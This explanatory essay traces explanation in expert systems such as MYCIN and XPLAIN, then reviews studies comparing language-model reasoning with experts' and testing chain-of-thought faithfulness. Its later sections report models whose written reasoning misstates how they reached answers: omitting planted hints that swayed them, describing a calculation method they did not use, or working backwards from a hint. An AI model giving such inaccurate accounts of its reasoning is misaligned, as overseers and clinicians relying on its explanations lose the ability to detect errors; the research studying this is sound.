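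Much of the strategy came from one physician, Tim Beckett, who had a reputation at Stanford as a good teacher. Clancey and Letsinger recorded his classes and interviews and found that he often gave advice with no medical content. He told one student to "ask a couple of general questions" before narrowing the focus. As with the radiologists, what an expert tells students may differ from what the expert does. As a partial check, Clancey analysed how Beckett's best student reasoned and found that the student followed the procedure Beckett taught. That suggests the procedure is usable, but one student isn't enough to establish that doctors in general diagnose this way. Clancey also doesn't claim that people consciously go through such general rules.

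Preliminary runs gave results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions. But the version in the published example had only one or two rules for most hypotheses, and Clancey and Letsinger acknowledge that they didn't yet know how urgency, cost or human values enter into a diagnosis. Some of the old problem also recurred in the meta-rules, which ran in an order that sometimes reflected a strategy the program hadn't recorded.

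### Keeping the designer's reasons

William Swartout met the same difficulty at MIT with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program unrelated to MYCIN. It recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at only slightly more than the useful dose, and reduced the dose for patients likely to be unusually sensitive to it. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) shows the explanations the program produced by translating its own code into English.

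One trace shows how the program dealt with a patient who had myxedema, a thyroid condition. The program added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction". Three of these four steps are book-keeping. The trace never plainly states that the patient will get less of the drug, which is the one thing a doctor would want to know.

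The program also couldn't give the medical reason for reducing the digitalis dose. Digitalis can make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and a high level of calcium in the blood does the same. Together they can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The programmer had to know this to write the code, but the code runs just as well without stating it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

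In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and more senior trainees use the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some wanted to know how it had calculated something, which the old program could explain. Others asked for a justification, such as why it recommended reducing the dose temporarily (the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug). Some didn't understand the program's questions. One user, asked whether kidney function was stable, wondered whether "stable" included function that was abnormal but steady. Swartout didn't analyse the sessions formally, but people in them asked for things that no translation of the code could supply.

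The easiest solution was to write explanations in advance and store them with the code. Swartout rejected it because programmers can change the code without changing the text, so an accurate explanation may become wrong without anyone noticing.

Swartout's (1983) own solution, XPLAIN, used a second program to write the advisor program. XPLAIN separates the knowledge this program-writer needs into a domain model, which contains facts such as the effect of calcium on the heart, and domain principles, which contain methods such as how to allow for a patient's sensitivity to a drug. The program-writer starts with an abstract goal, such as giving the drug safely, and breaks it into increasingly specific steps until it has working code, recording each decision. If a doctor later asks why the advisor needs the calcium level, the explanation can draw on that record.

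The separation also meant that most of the principles Swartout wrote to allow for sensitivity to digitalis could be used for any drug, given different facts. He rebuilt major parts of the advisor this way and judged the new explanations superior. He had learned what people wanted to ask from the 1979 sessions, but these came before XPLAIN, so they can't show whether doctors found its answers better. XPLAIN also didn't deal with users who misunderstood a term.

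An XPLAIN justification explains why the code is the way it is, rather than tracing the consultation. The advisor doesn't reason about pacemakers while it calculates a dose. The justification is still reliable, because it gives the reasons that produced the code. This is a wider kind of faithfulness than MYCIN's, and probably more useful to a doctor who doubts a recommendation.

Swartout and others developed the idea further in the Explainable Expert Systems project. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists the project's requirements, starting with fidelity. Moore and Paris cite Swartout for the principle that, for people to trust an explanation, it must accurately reflect what the system knows and how it reasons. They therefore insist on generating explanations from the same knowledge the program uses to solve problems. The project's methods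 supported advisory systems for improving computer programs, finding faults in a space station and treating patients in cardiac intensive care. They also included a planner that Moore and Swartout designed to handle follow-up questions (*A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, 1989).

Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues observe in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that developers were slow to adopt such frameworks because of the extra work. Developers had to describe their knowledge in a more abstract form than the program needed for its main job, and they saw this as having little to do with getting the right answer.

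### A separate line of explanation

Michael Wick and William Thompson took a different approach and left the program as it was. The abstract of their *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992) argues that existing explanations were little more than detailed traces, so they suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users. A good explanation often has to rearrange the reasoning substantially and bring in new information. Wick and Thompson therefore treated explanation as a problem in its own right. After the expert system reaches its conclusion, a separate process uses additional knowledge of the subject to build an argument from the data to that conclusion. This reconstructed explanation follows a "line of explanation", which they distinguish from the "line of reasoning" the system used.

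Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, defends this partly by comparison with human experts, who also fill gaps in their memory of how they solved a problem, for instance from textbooks. Wick suggests this freedom may be one reason human explanations are so good. He also thinks it could free developers from designing a program's reasoning around what its users can follow. If the real method is too complicated for a particular user, the explainer could substitute a simpler one.

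This violates Swartout's requirement. Suppose a program concludes that *E. coli* is causing a patient's meningitis only because someone has wrongly recorded the patient as an alcoholic. The patient also takes steroids, but a typing error has disabled the rule about them. An explainer with good medical knowledge searches for a path from the patient's data to *E. coli* and prints the one that runs through steroids. The doctor reads a sound argument and agrees. A plain trace would have mentioned alcoholism, and a doctor who knew that the patient never drank would have noticed the mistake. The reconstructed explanation hides both errors, and the program's answer for the next patient may not happen to be right for another reason.

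Wick and Thompson's explanations depend partly on the actual line of reasoning, so their method isn't as free as this example might suggest. But the connections can come from elsewhere, and the reader has no obvious way to tell which ones did. Comparing the method with how human experts explain themselves doesn't resolve this problem, because Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that people who reconstruct their reasons can be wrong about them while sounding quite convincing. A machine that copies the practice may have the same fault.

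Reconstruction can still be useful as a check on the answer. Wick points out that trying to justify a rule independently may reveal exceptions the system missed, just as people sometimes spot a flaw in their approach while explaining it to a colleague. There is good reason to doubt a conclusion if the explainer can't find a respectable argument for it. Finding one makes the conclusion more credible, but doesn't show whether the program reached it properly.

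Barzilay and colleagues object on practical grounds that the explainer has to repeat much of the reasoning the expert system has already done. As a compromise, they propose that the expert system fill in a second representation, designed for communication, while it reasons. This avoids the duplication and makes the explanation less likely to include an argument the system never used, because the content comes from the system's own run. Someone still has to design the second representation, and what it leaves out won't appear in the explanation.

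### Did MYCIN need to think like a doctor?

MYCIN's builders had a reply to at least some of this criticism. Scott, Clancey and two colleagues wrote in 1977 that a consultation system "need not be a psychological model" of human reasoning. They cared that the program and the expert used similar knowledge and reached similar answers. If the rules adequately showed why the program had taken an action, printing them was enough of an explanation.

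This position is reasonable for the readers they had in mind. A specialist who sees that steroids point to *E. coli* already knows why and only needs reminding. MYCIN's builders later described the missing support as a particularly severe problem in teaching, where students may lack that knowledge. The position is weaker on strategy, because even a specialist can't make medical sense of an arbitrary order of questions. It also depends on the rules adequately showing why the program did what it did, and Clancey devoted much of his later work to arguing that they often don't.

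Simple rules did have advantages, which Clancey acknowledged. In a postscript to his 1983 analysis, he notes that MYCIN was influential because it worked well. Its uniform rules made knowledge easy to encode, so the team could build and test the program quickly at a time when little was known about how to do so. Clancey could also work out what the rules were missing because he could read them.

Ten years later he returned to the subject in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993). He still thought the distinction between strategy, structure and support held up, but he had changed his mind about much of the rest. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." The team had imagined that knowledge sat in experts' heads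 and that their job was to move it into the program and then into the users, a role he compared to that of priests handing down commandments.

This changed Clancey's view of justification. He had treated the support for a rule as an objective record of why it was correct. He now thought that people could give any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances changed, and that it was more useful to record what had been wrong with the previous version and what the new one was meant to fix. This is closer to what Swartout tried to preserve. But Swartout's record came from a program applying fixed principles, while Clancey had in mind a community of users and experts who would keep revising the goals.

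He had also come to see a drawback to making everything explicit. A programmer can replace a rule of thumb such as "ask the general question first" with the exact conditions under which it makes sense, for example that the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. The program then needs data on how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry, and it may fail to apply the rule when it would have helped. So improving a program's explanations in this way may make the program less robust.

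Finally, Clancey admitted that he had thought of explanation as something the program delivers. He had left out the negotiation, described in later studies of radio phone-in shows, in which callers and experts work out together what the problem is and what the expert can help with. If he could start again, he wrote, he would take the original MYCIN into the medical school before building any tutor. He would show students cases it handled well, then challenge them to find clinic patients it could not handle and to explain why it failed.

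## Do language models reason the way experts do?

A language model's chain of thought is easier to mistake for a doctor's thinking than MYCIN's list of rules was, because the model learned to write from text that people wrote, including case reports and worked solutions. To find out how closely it resembles human reasoning, researchers have compared models' chains of thought with recordings of people solving problems, with experts' published arguments, and with the reasons experts give for their judgements. They have mostly lacked records of experts thinking aloud about the same problems as the models.

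### Twenty-eight elements

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, made the largest of these comparisons, which they first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026. From decades of psychology they drew up a list of 28 "cognitive elements" in four groups:

- Four are properties that sound reasoning keeps throughout, such as logical coherence, which means not contradicting oneself.
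- Five are controls that manage the reasoning. They include self-awareness (judging what one knows and whether one can solve the problem) and evaluation (judging whether the whole attempt is on track).
- Seven are ways of organising knowledge, for instance in sequence, in a hierarchy or by cause and effect.
- Twelve are operations, such as selective attention (picking out the details that matter), verification (checking a single step), backtracking, and forward chaining, which means working from known facts towards the goal.

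In their example, a child building a LEGO spaceship verifies by tugging at a wing to see if it holds, and evaluates by wondering whether the ship is coming together at all.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 annotated the traces, marking the passages that showed each element and scoring the element 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) in each trace. The researchers had refined the instructions on pilot recordings from 18 people, which two human annotators had also scored. Longer traces contain more elements, so the researchers multiplied each score by log 368 / log *w*, where *w* is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the median length. An element that is clearly present in a trace of 736 words therefore scores about 1.8 instead of 2.

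Most of the 192,212 traces from 18 models have no human counterpart. About 18,000 come from image problems whose solutions people had curated and partly refined with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The comparison with people covers 30 problems, for which 236 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific produced 1,346 usable think-aloud protocols. Fifteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each produced one trace per problem, or 450 in all. They were three sizes of Qwen3, two of Olmo 3, six smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and DeepScaleR, s1.1, OpenThinker and DeepHermes-3.

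Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. After the adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces, and sequential organisation was 67% more common. People showed more self-awareness (by 7.5%) and more awareness of their circumstances (by 21.6%). Ericsson and Simon pointed out that people thinking aloud leave well-practised steps unsaid, so some of the gap may come from the method.

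The wording of the problems may also have contributed. In one, the solver has to imagine a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is warm in person, a situation people can easily put themselves in. A participant and Olmo-3-7B both diagnosed a mismatch in communication styles. The participant explained in 285 words that prompt replies were how they stayed connected and that the silence hurt. Olmo-3-7B took 744 words and treated the problem as someone else's request, discussing the situation "the user described".

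### Coherent when wrong

The clearest difference appears when the answers are wrong.

| Average score, adjusted for length | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

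When people went wrong, their spoken reasoning tended to become incoherent, and some remarked that they weren't good at this type of problem. The models' wrong traces were almost as coherent as their right ones. Li and colleagues suggest that a person's spoken trace follows their thinking, so it becomes incoherent when the thinking fails, whereas a language model may produce locally consistent text by default. A reader who judges a model's trace by its coherence would then miss most of the failures.

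The wrong traces did, however, contain far less checking. Verification fell from 0.79 to 0.21, a steeper drop than in people. So a reader would do better to look for checks than for contradictions, although a check may also be missing because there was nothing to recompute.

There are reasons to be careful with the table. GPT-4.1 both annotated the traces and graded the answers, judging whether each was at least as good as a reference answer. Where a problem had no checkable solution, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference. By this standard, 507 of the human answers were right and 836 were wrong. GPT-4.1 might grade a rambling spoken answer below a polished written one even if the substance was sound, and the rambling would also lower the answer's coherence score. Part of the human gap could therefore reflect style. The published averages also imply that the models got about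 80% right, leaving only around 90 wrong model traces.

The models also monitored themselves less on open-ended problems. Their verification score was 0.76 lower and their evaluation score 0.72 lower on case analyses, which have several parties and no single right answer, than on story problems, which put a calculation in a narrative. People's scores were 0.16 and 0.08 lower. Li and colleagues connect the models' drop with training, since developers often reward models on problems whose answers a program can check. Such training might teach a model to check its work only on problems where checking is easy.

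The order of steps mattered too. In the larger collection, traces on problems that call for a diagnosis and a remedy started with forward chaining 45% of the time, more often than with any other element. But the sequence most associated with success started with selective attention. Li and colleagues compare this with an old finding that experts in physics work out which principles a problem involves before they start solving it. Patel and Groen's cardiologists reasoned purely forward when they were right, and forward chaining was also among the best predictors of success here, for both people and models. The cardiologists may have picked out the relevant facts first, but so quickly that the step didn't appear in their explanations.

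To test whether models could follow the better order, the researchers turned the successful sequences into written instructions. The five most capable models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, while the five weakest lost 3.6 points across all problem types. This suggests that the stronger models can carry out steps they usually leave out. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers for the open-ended problems, so some of the gain may come from answering more like Claude.

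None of this compares models with experts. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers wrote the problems to require no specialist knowledge. That suited their purpose, but Elstein's group had found that knowledge accounts for most of the difference between good and poor diagnosticians. An expert might also score badly on the 28 elements, because a doctor who says "gout" and then asks two questions gives an annotator very little to mark.

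### The written case

In medicine, the best-known comparison of language models with experts is a 2025 blinded test of Dr. CaBot, a program that can run on different models, such as OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5.4. The five internists in the study misidentified the author in 46 of 62 trials, including one "unsure" answer counted as a mistake.

Buckley and colleagues tested the written case, not the thinking behind it. The internists would have read the same pages and made the same guesses even if the program or the physician had identified the disease immediately and then composed an argument leading up to it.

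Other parts of the study are more directly relevant to how the models reason. The researchers split 377 cases into the events that had revealed the information, about eight per case, and gave them to o3 and GPT-4o in order. After the first event, o3's list of diagnoses included the right disease in 27% of cases and GPT-4o's in 24%. By the fifth, accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points for o3 and 15 for GPT-4o. Like doctors, the models proposed diagnoses early and improved them as evidence came in, but the scores don't show which piece of evidence changed the list, or why.

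In another test, the researchers removed normal findings that a doctor has to look for deliberately, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. The accuracy of the models' first-choice diagnosis fell by only about 2–3% on average. An experienced doctor asks about fever in a patient with a swollen toe because a "no" is informative. The models may make little use of such answers, or the published cases may contain enough other clues. Physicians would have to diagnose the same shortened cases to show whether experts differ from the models here.

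Buckley and colleagues also ran the program, using GPT-5.4, on referral letters for 72 patients with undiagnosed diseases. Its first choice matched the established or suspected diagnosis in 35 cases, but in only six of the 26 where the letter didn't mention that diagnosis. Suspicions that doctors had already written in the letters may partly explain the other matches.

### Same verdict, different reasons

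DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, asked three language models to judge whether a chatbot's answer to a patient's medical question had left out something important. The models were Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (a version of Llama with extra biomedical training) and GPT-5 Mini. The researchers then compared the models' explanations with what clinicians had written about the same answers.

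The judge and the clinician agreed in 8,725 cases that an answer was incomplete. The judge named the clinician's main concern in 24.6% of these cases, their concerns partly overlapped in 45.2%, and they did not overlap in 30.2%. The scoring was fairly generous, because a judge that listed ten omissions got full credit if the clinician's main concern was among them.

One question put to the chatbot was about lifting weights while pregnant. The clinician's criticism was that the answer didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The model's criticism was that the answer didn't say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Both criticisms are sensible, so a reason that differs from the clinician's isn't necessarily bad. But a program that rewrote the answer using the model's criticism would have left out the warning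 the clinician wanted.

The 24.6% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on language models' judgments. GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, decided whether the reasons matched, guided by a small set of examples that two of the researchers had labelled. On HealthBench, the larger of the two question sets, clinicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 applied them to produce the "clinician" verdict.

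The judges were also poor at the task. Given a random pair of one complete and one incomplete answer, they gave the complete one the better score between 49% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Clinicians' criteria marked 77% of the HealthBench answers as incomplete, so a judge could often agree with the clinicians by finding fault with nearly every answer. Many of the shared verdicts must have been coincidences, and there is no reason to expect that the judges and clinicians reached those for the same reasons. The result counts strongly against using these models in place of clinicians, but it is weaker evidence about models that judge well.

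It would also help to know how often two clinicians name the same omission in a chatbot's answer. If internists and family physicians consider different hypotheses, they may also notice different omissions.

### The right diagnosis, then the wrong answer

A trace may also differ from the answer that follows it. *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model that reasons at length before answering, on 40 rare cases, each in five versions. The fullest version was the original narrative, the next left out the name of the disease, and the other three removed progressively more of the important clues. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the output.

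GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong final diagnosis in 86 of its 200 attempts, and in 68.6% of those the right disease appeared in its reasoning trace. The same was true of 44.0% of HuatuoGPT's 100 failures. Ajmal and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between reasoning and output, in which the model reaches the right diagnosis but doesn't give it as its final answer.

That reading is too strong, because the prompt told both models to list three to five candidate diagnoses, weigh each against the evidence and eliminate the unlikely ones. A doctor who considers a disease and wrongly rejects it has made an error of judgement, but the conclusion is still consistent with the doctor's reasoning. The researchers used a program to detect whether the right diagnosis appeared in the trace. Someone would have to read the trace to tell whether the model favoured that diagnosis until the last line or listed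 it and dismissed it. Many of these failures may resemble those of DeepRare, which often weighted a patient's signs wrongly.

The expert scores, given by medically trained readers, are more revealing. On the versions with the fewest clues, scores for diagnostic precision dropped to 0.45 out of 1, but GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.88 for clear communication. Its score for the depth of its justifications never fell below 0.50, even when the diagnosis was wrong. This resembles the coherent but wrong reasoning traces in the comparison with the public.

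When HuatuoGPT missed the diagnosis, its justifications often scored 0.25, which made its failures easier to see. Language models therefore don't all justify wrong diagnoses coherently. GPT-4o-mini sounded like an expert thinking whether or not its diagnosis was right, but the prompt may have contributed to this contrast. The researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini, but not HuatuoGPT, to think aloud like a senior diagnostician, and suggested phrases such as "At first, I wondered if".

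### Does a good score for reasoning rule out pattern matching?

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, in which Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the notes, test results and scans of real inpatients at a hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists had reviewed 300 of the cases and agreed on a diagnosis and the reasoning for it. The models, all from late 2025 or earlier, were GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Pro (in preview), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude 4.1 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4.1 Fast.

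Across 3,033 case-model pairs, scores for clinical reasoning and diagnosis were closely correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.85. On scales from 1 to 5, the two scores never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

A correlation between the accuracy of a model's diagnoses and the quality of its written reasoning doesn't show that the model reasons the way experts do. Suppose a program finds the past patient whose record looks most like the new one, copies that patient's diagnosis, and has a text generator write the standard textbook argument for it. The argument will look good when the copied diagnosis is right and bad when it is wrong, because it will be about whichever disease the program copied. The two scores will therefore rise and fall together, although the program only matched patterns. The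 correlation is, however, evidence against the possibility that a model writes vague reasoning to fit any diagnosis.

The scoring method makes the problem worse. A jury of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 4.1 Opus) assigned both scores. It received the model's output and the specialists' diagnosis, but not the patient's notes or the specialists' reasoning. So it couldn't check whether a blood result cited in an argument belonged to that patient, or whether the specialists had relied on the same evidence. When the diagnosis was wrong, the jury seems to have had little basis for giving the reasoning a high score.

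The specialist panels had read the notes and scored 300 model outputs themselves, so their scores would make a better test. In CLExEval, where medically trained people did the scoring, the correlation between depth of justification and diagnostic precision was lower, at 0.69, though the scales were different. Even specialists may not agree on what good reasoning looks like. When a second panel in Johannesburg rescored 30 outputs, also without the notes, its reasoning marks had a correlation of only 0.31 with the first panel's.

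The researchers in the same study discovered that they had accidentally supplied the radiologists' written reports as tiny, unreadable images, so they ran the cases again with legible ones. The models had the scans both times. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 2.90 to 3.28 and GPT-5 Mini's from 3.05 to 3.26, while Claude 4.1 Opus's hardly changed. Most of the models were evidently getting information from the reports that they hadn't got from the scans. Removing evidence and seeing what changes is a more direct way to study reasoning than asking a jury to grade it.

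The study also raises doubts about using expert judgment as the standard. The most senior panels made new diagnoses for the 20 cases in which the models and the specialists disagreed most, after seeing what both had said. GPT-5.1 matched the new diagnoses better than the original specialists did, scoring 3.29 to their 2.57. The cases were few and deliberately chosen, and the senior doctors weren't blinded. Still, a model that disagrees with an expert panel may be closer to the truth, so disagreement alone shouldn't count as an error.

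### Mathematics

Outside medicine, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar link between checking and success in mathematical traces. The researchers collected solutions by 15 models to 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions. They used GPT-5 to label all 410,991 sentences by stage, and it agreed with human annotators on 86% of a test sample. The researcher Alan Schoenfeld had identified seven of the stages in the 1980s from videotapes of students and mathematicians thinking aloud: reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying and monitoring. Li, Fan and colleagues added an eighth for giving the answer.

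Models that reason at length spread their output across the stages. When Qwen3-32B ran with this kind of reasoning, 37% of its text was implementation (the actual calculation), 12% was exploration and 11% was verification. Without it, implementation rose to 66%, while exploration fell to 1% and verification to 3%. In the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and similar models, analysis came near the beginning and calculation in the middle, and verification increased towards the end.

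After exploring an idea it wasn't sure of, the model more often took stock or analysed the problem again in right solutions, and more often continued the calculation or stopped in wrong ones. This agrees with the missing checks that Li, Kargupta and colleagues found on everyday problems. It also fits Schoenfeld's view that people's success depends on how they manage their knowledge as well as on how much they have.

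Li, Fan and colleagues didn't apply the same procedure to any human solutions, so we can't tell whether a mathematician's proportions would look like a model's. Borrowing categories from research on people also makes some resemblance inevitable. Every sentence must be given one of the eight labels, so a step with no human counterpart would get the closest one, even if it fitted poorly. The 28 elements have a similar weakness because they include only things people do, so they can't show where a model does something else.

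Both methods also need a trace, and some companies don't release one. For o1-mini and o3-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, Li, Fan and colleagues had only the final responses, in which exploration made up less than 1% of the text. The models may have explored a great deal in the unreleased traces. Ajmal and colleagues left out GPT-5.1-chat because it consistently refused to write out step-by-step diagnostic reasoning and offered a short explanation instead. As a result, researchers have mostly compared people with older or openly available models, and their findings may not hold for the strongest systems.

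## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A chain of thought could resemble an expert's reasoning in every respect and still misrepresent how the model got its answer. Researchers often overlook this possibility. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

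### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example of how a model's written reasoning can differ from the way it reached its answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has developed methods for finding patterns of activity inside a model that represent particular concepts, and for following how one pattern affects the next. Its researchers used these methods to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

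The researchers found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out only its last digit. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, and the last digit must be 5 because 6 plus 9 ends in 5, the total can only be 95. This process doesn't involve carrying a one, but when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, in which 6 plus 9 makes 15 and the one goes into the next column.

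Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing arithmetic in a single step. The same could be true of diagnosis, which a model learns to explain partly from published cases.

The model explained the addition afterwards, when asked, so its explanation is more like the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings than a think-aloud protocol. If the model had written out the carrying before it answered, that text might have been the actual calculation. The researchers also looked at some reasoning written before the answer. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, they found internal activity for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. On one that needed the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. When they gave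 it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

These methods capture only a fraction of a model's computation, so researchers could miss a calculation that the model performed. They also take hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words. For long traces, most researchers use tests that require only the model's text.

### Planting a hint

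The best-known of these tests works much like Maier's puzzle with the swinging cord. The experimenter plants a cue, sees whether behaviour changes, and checks whether the subject's account mentions the cue. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Choose a wrong option at random, say B, and ask again with a hint added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
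3. Keep the case only if the model switches to B.
4. Check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. A trace that argues for B from the facts of the question but doesn't mention the professor counts as unfaithful, even if the argument is good.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, showing that suggested answers and similar cues could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied it to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, they found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

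Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and got much higher rates. In 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, the trace acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, and the version of R1 may have been different, but the scoring also matters a great deal. Young scored the same traces in two ways:

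| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

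In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint. The other method accepted any trace containing a phrase such as "professor believes", and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. A trace that mentioned the professor but gave other reasons for choosing B could therefore pass the second method and fail the first. In a companion paper, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness, measured this way, is not an objective property of a model. Even with the more generous method, about one trace in six failed to acknowledge a hint that had apparently changed the answer.

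*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports more recent experiments on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The work was done with an automated research system at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Every model still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely acknowledged the hints. However, the companies release only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the full traces may contain acknowledgements that the summaries omit.

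The same experiments show how hard the scoring can be. In one, DeepSeek-R1 got a question about contract law with a fake answer key that correctly gave B as the answer. In its trace, R1 worked through the relevant legal rule, reached B, and added, "The metadata says answer is B, so that confirms". Claude Opus 4.8 scored this as unfaithful because the argument would have led to B without the hint, while the older Claude 3 Opus scored it as faithful. But the researchers gave correct hints only on questions that a model had previously got wrong. Either R1 found the right argument on its second attempt, or the hint steered it towards that argument, and it isn't possible to tell which from the text.

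*CRoS* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by using only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then adding hints that point to wrong answers. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

Which text people read also matters. Many models write a long trace and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced an open-weight model, only the trace acknowledged the hint. In another 11.8%, neither the trace nor the answer did. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time. These omissions aren't necessarily concealment, since an answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short.

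### Leaving something out

A model can fail to mention a hint without giving a false account of its reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation involves a vast number of operations, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. Many of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures, including more than half of them for some models. When the models were allowed to write more, they also mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

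*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a model might leave a hint out of its trace because the sentences there generally help it with its task, and mentioning the hint may not. The paper also argues that the hint can influence the reasoning as the model writes it, so many of these traces aren't simply excuses written after the decision. The steps may then have helped produce the answer, even though the trace omits the hint that biased them. Similarly, a colleague's diagnosis on a referral letter may influence a doctor's reasoning without appearing in the doctor's explanation.

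This matters most when the cue is something a reader wouldn't think to look for. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Sometimes a plain summary stated the user's politics, and sometimes the model had to infer them from raw material such as emails. This information came either in the user's message or from a tool, a program the model calls to fetch something.

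A trace can mention a preference without recording a decision to act on it, so Gema and colleagues looked for the decision. Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models' traces recorded the decision less often when the preference had to be inferred than when it was stated, and less often when it came from a tool than when it came in a message. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source didn't reliably help. Diagnostic programs that search for similar cases, such as Dr. CaBot, get much of their material through tools. But the study tested preferences, not medical evidence, so it doesn't show whether traces also understate the influence of a retrieved case.

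Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes solutions in which models took plainly illogical shortcuts without acknowledging them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions in a fresh session, it flagged all 13 that people had confirmed contained such a shortcut. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also wrongly flagged 40 of the 69 solutions in the set, so its reviews are weak evidence of what it recognised while writing.

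### Deleting the evidence

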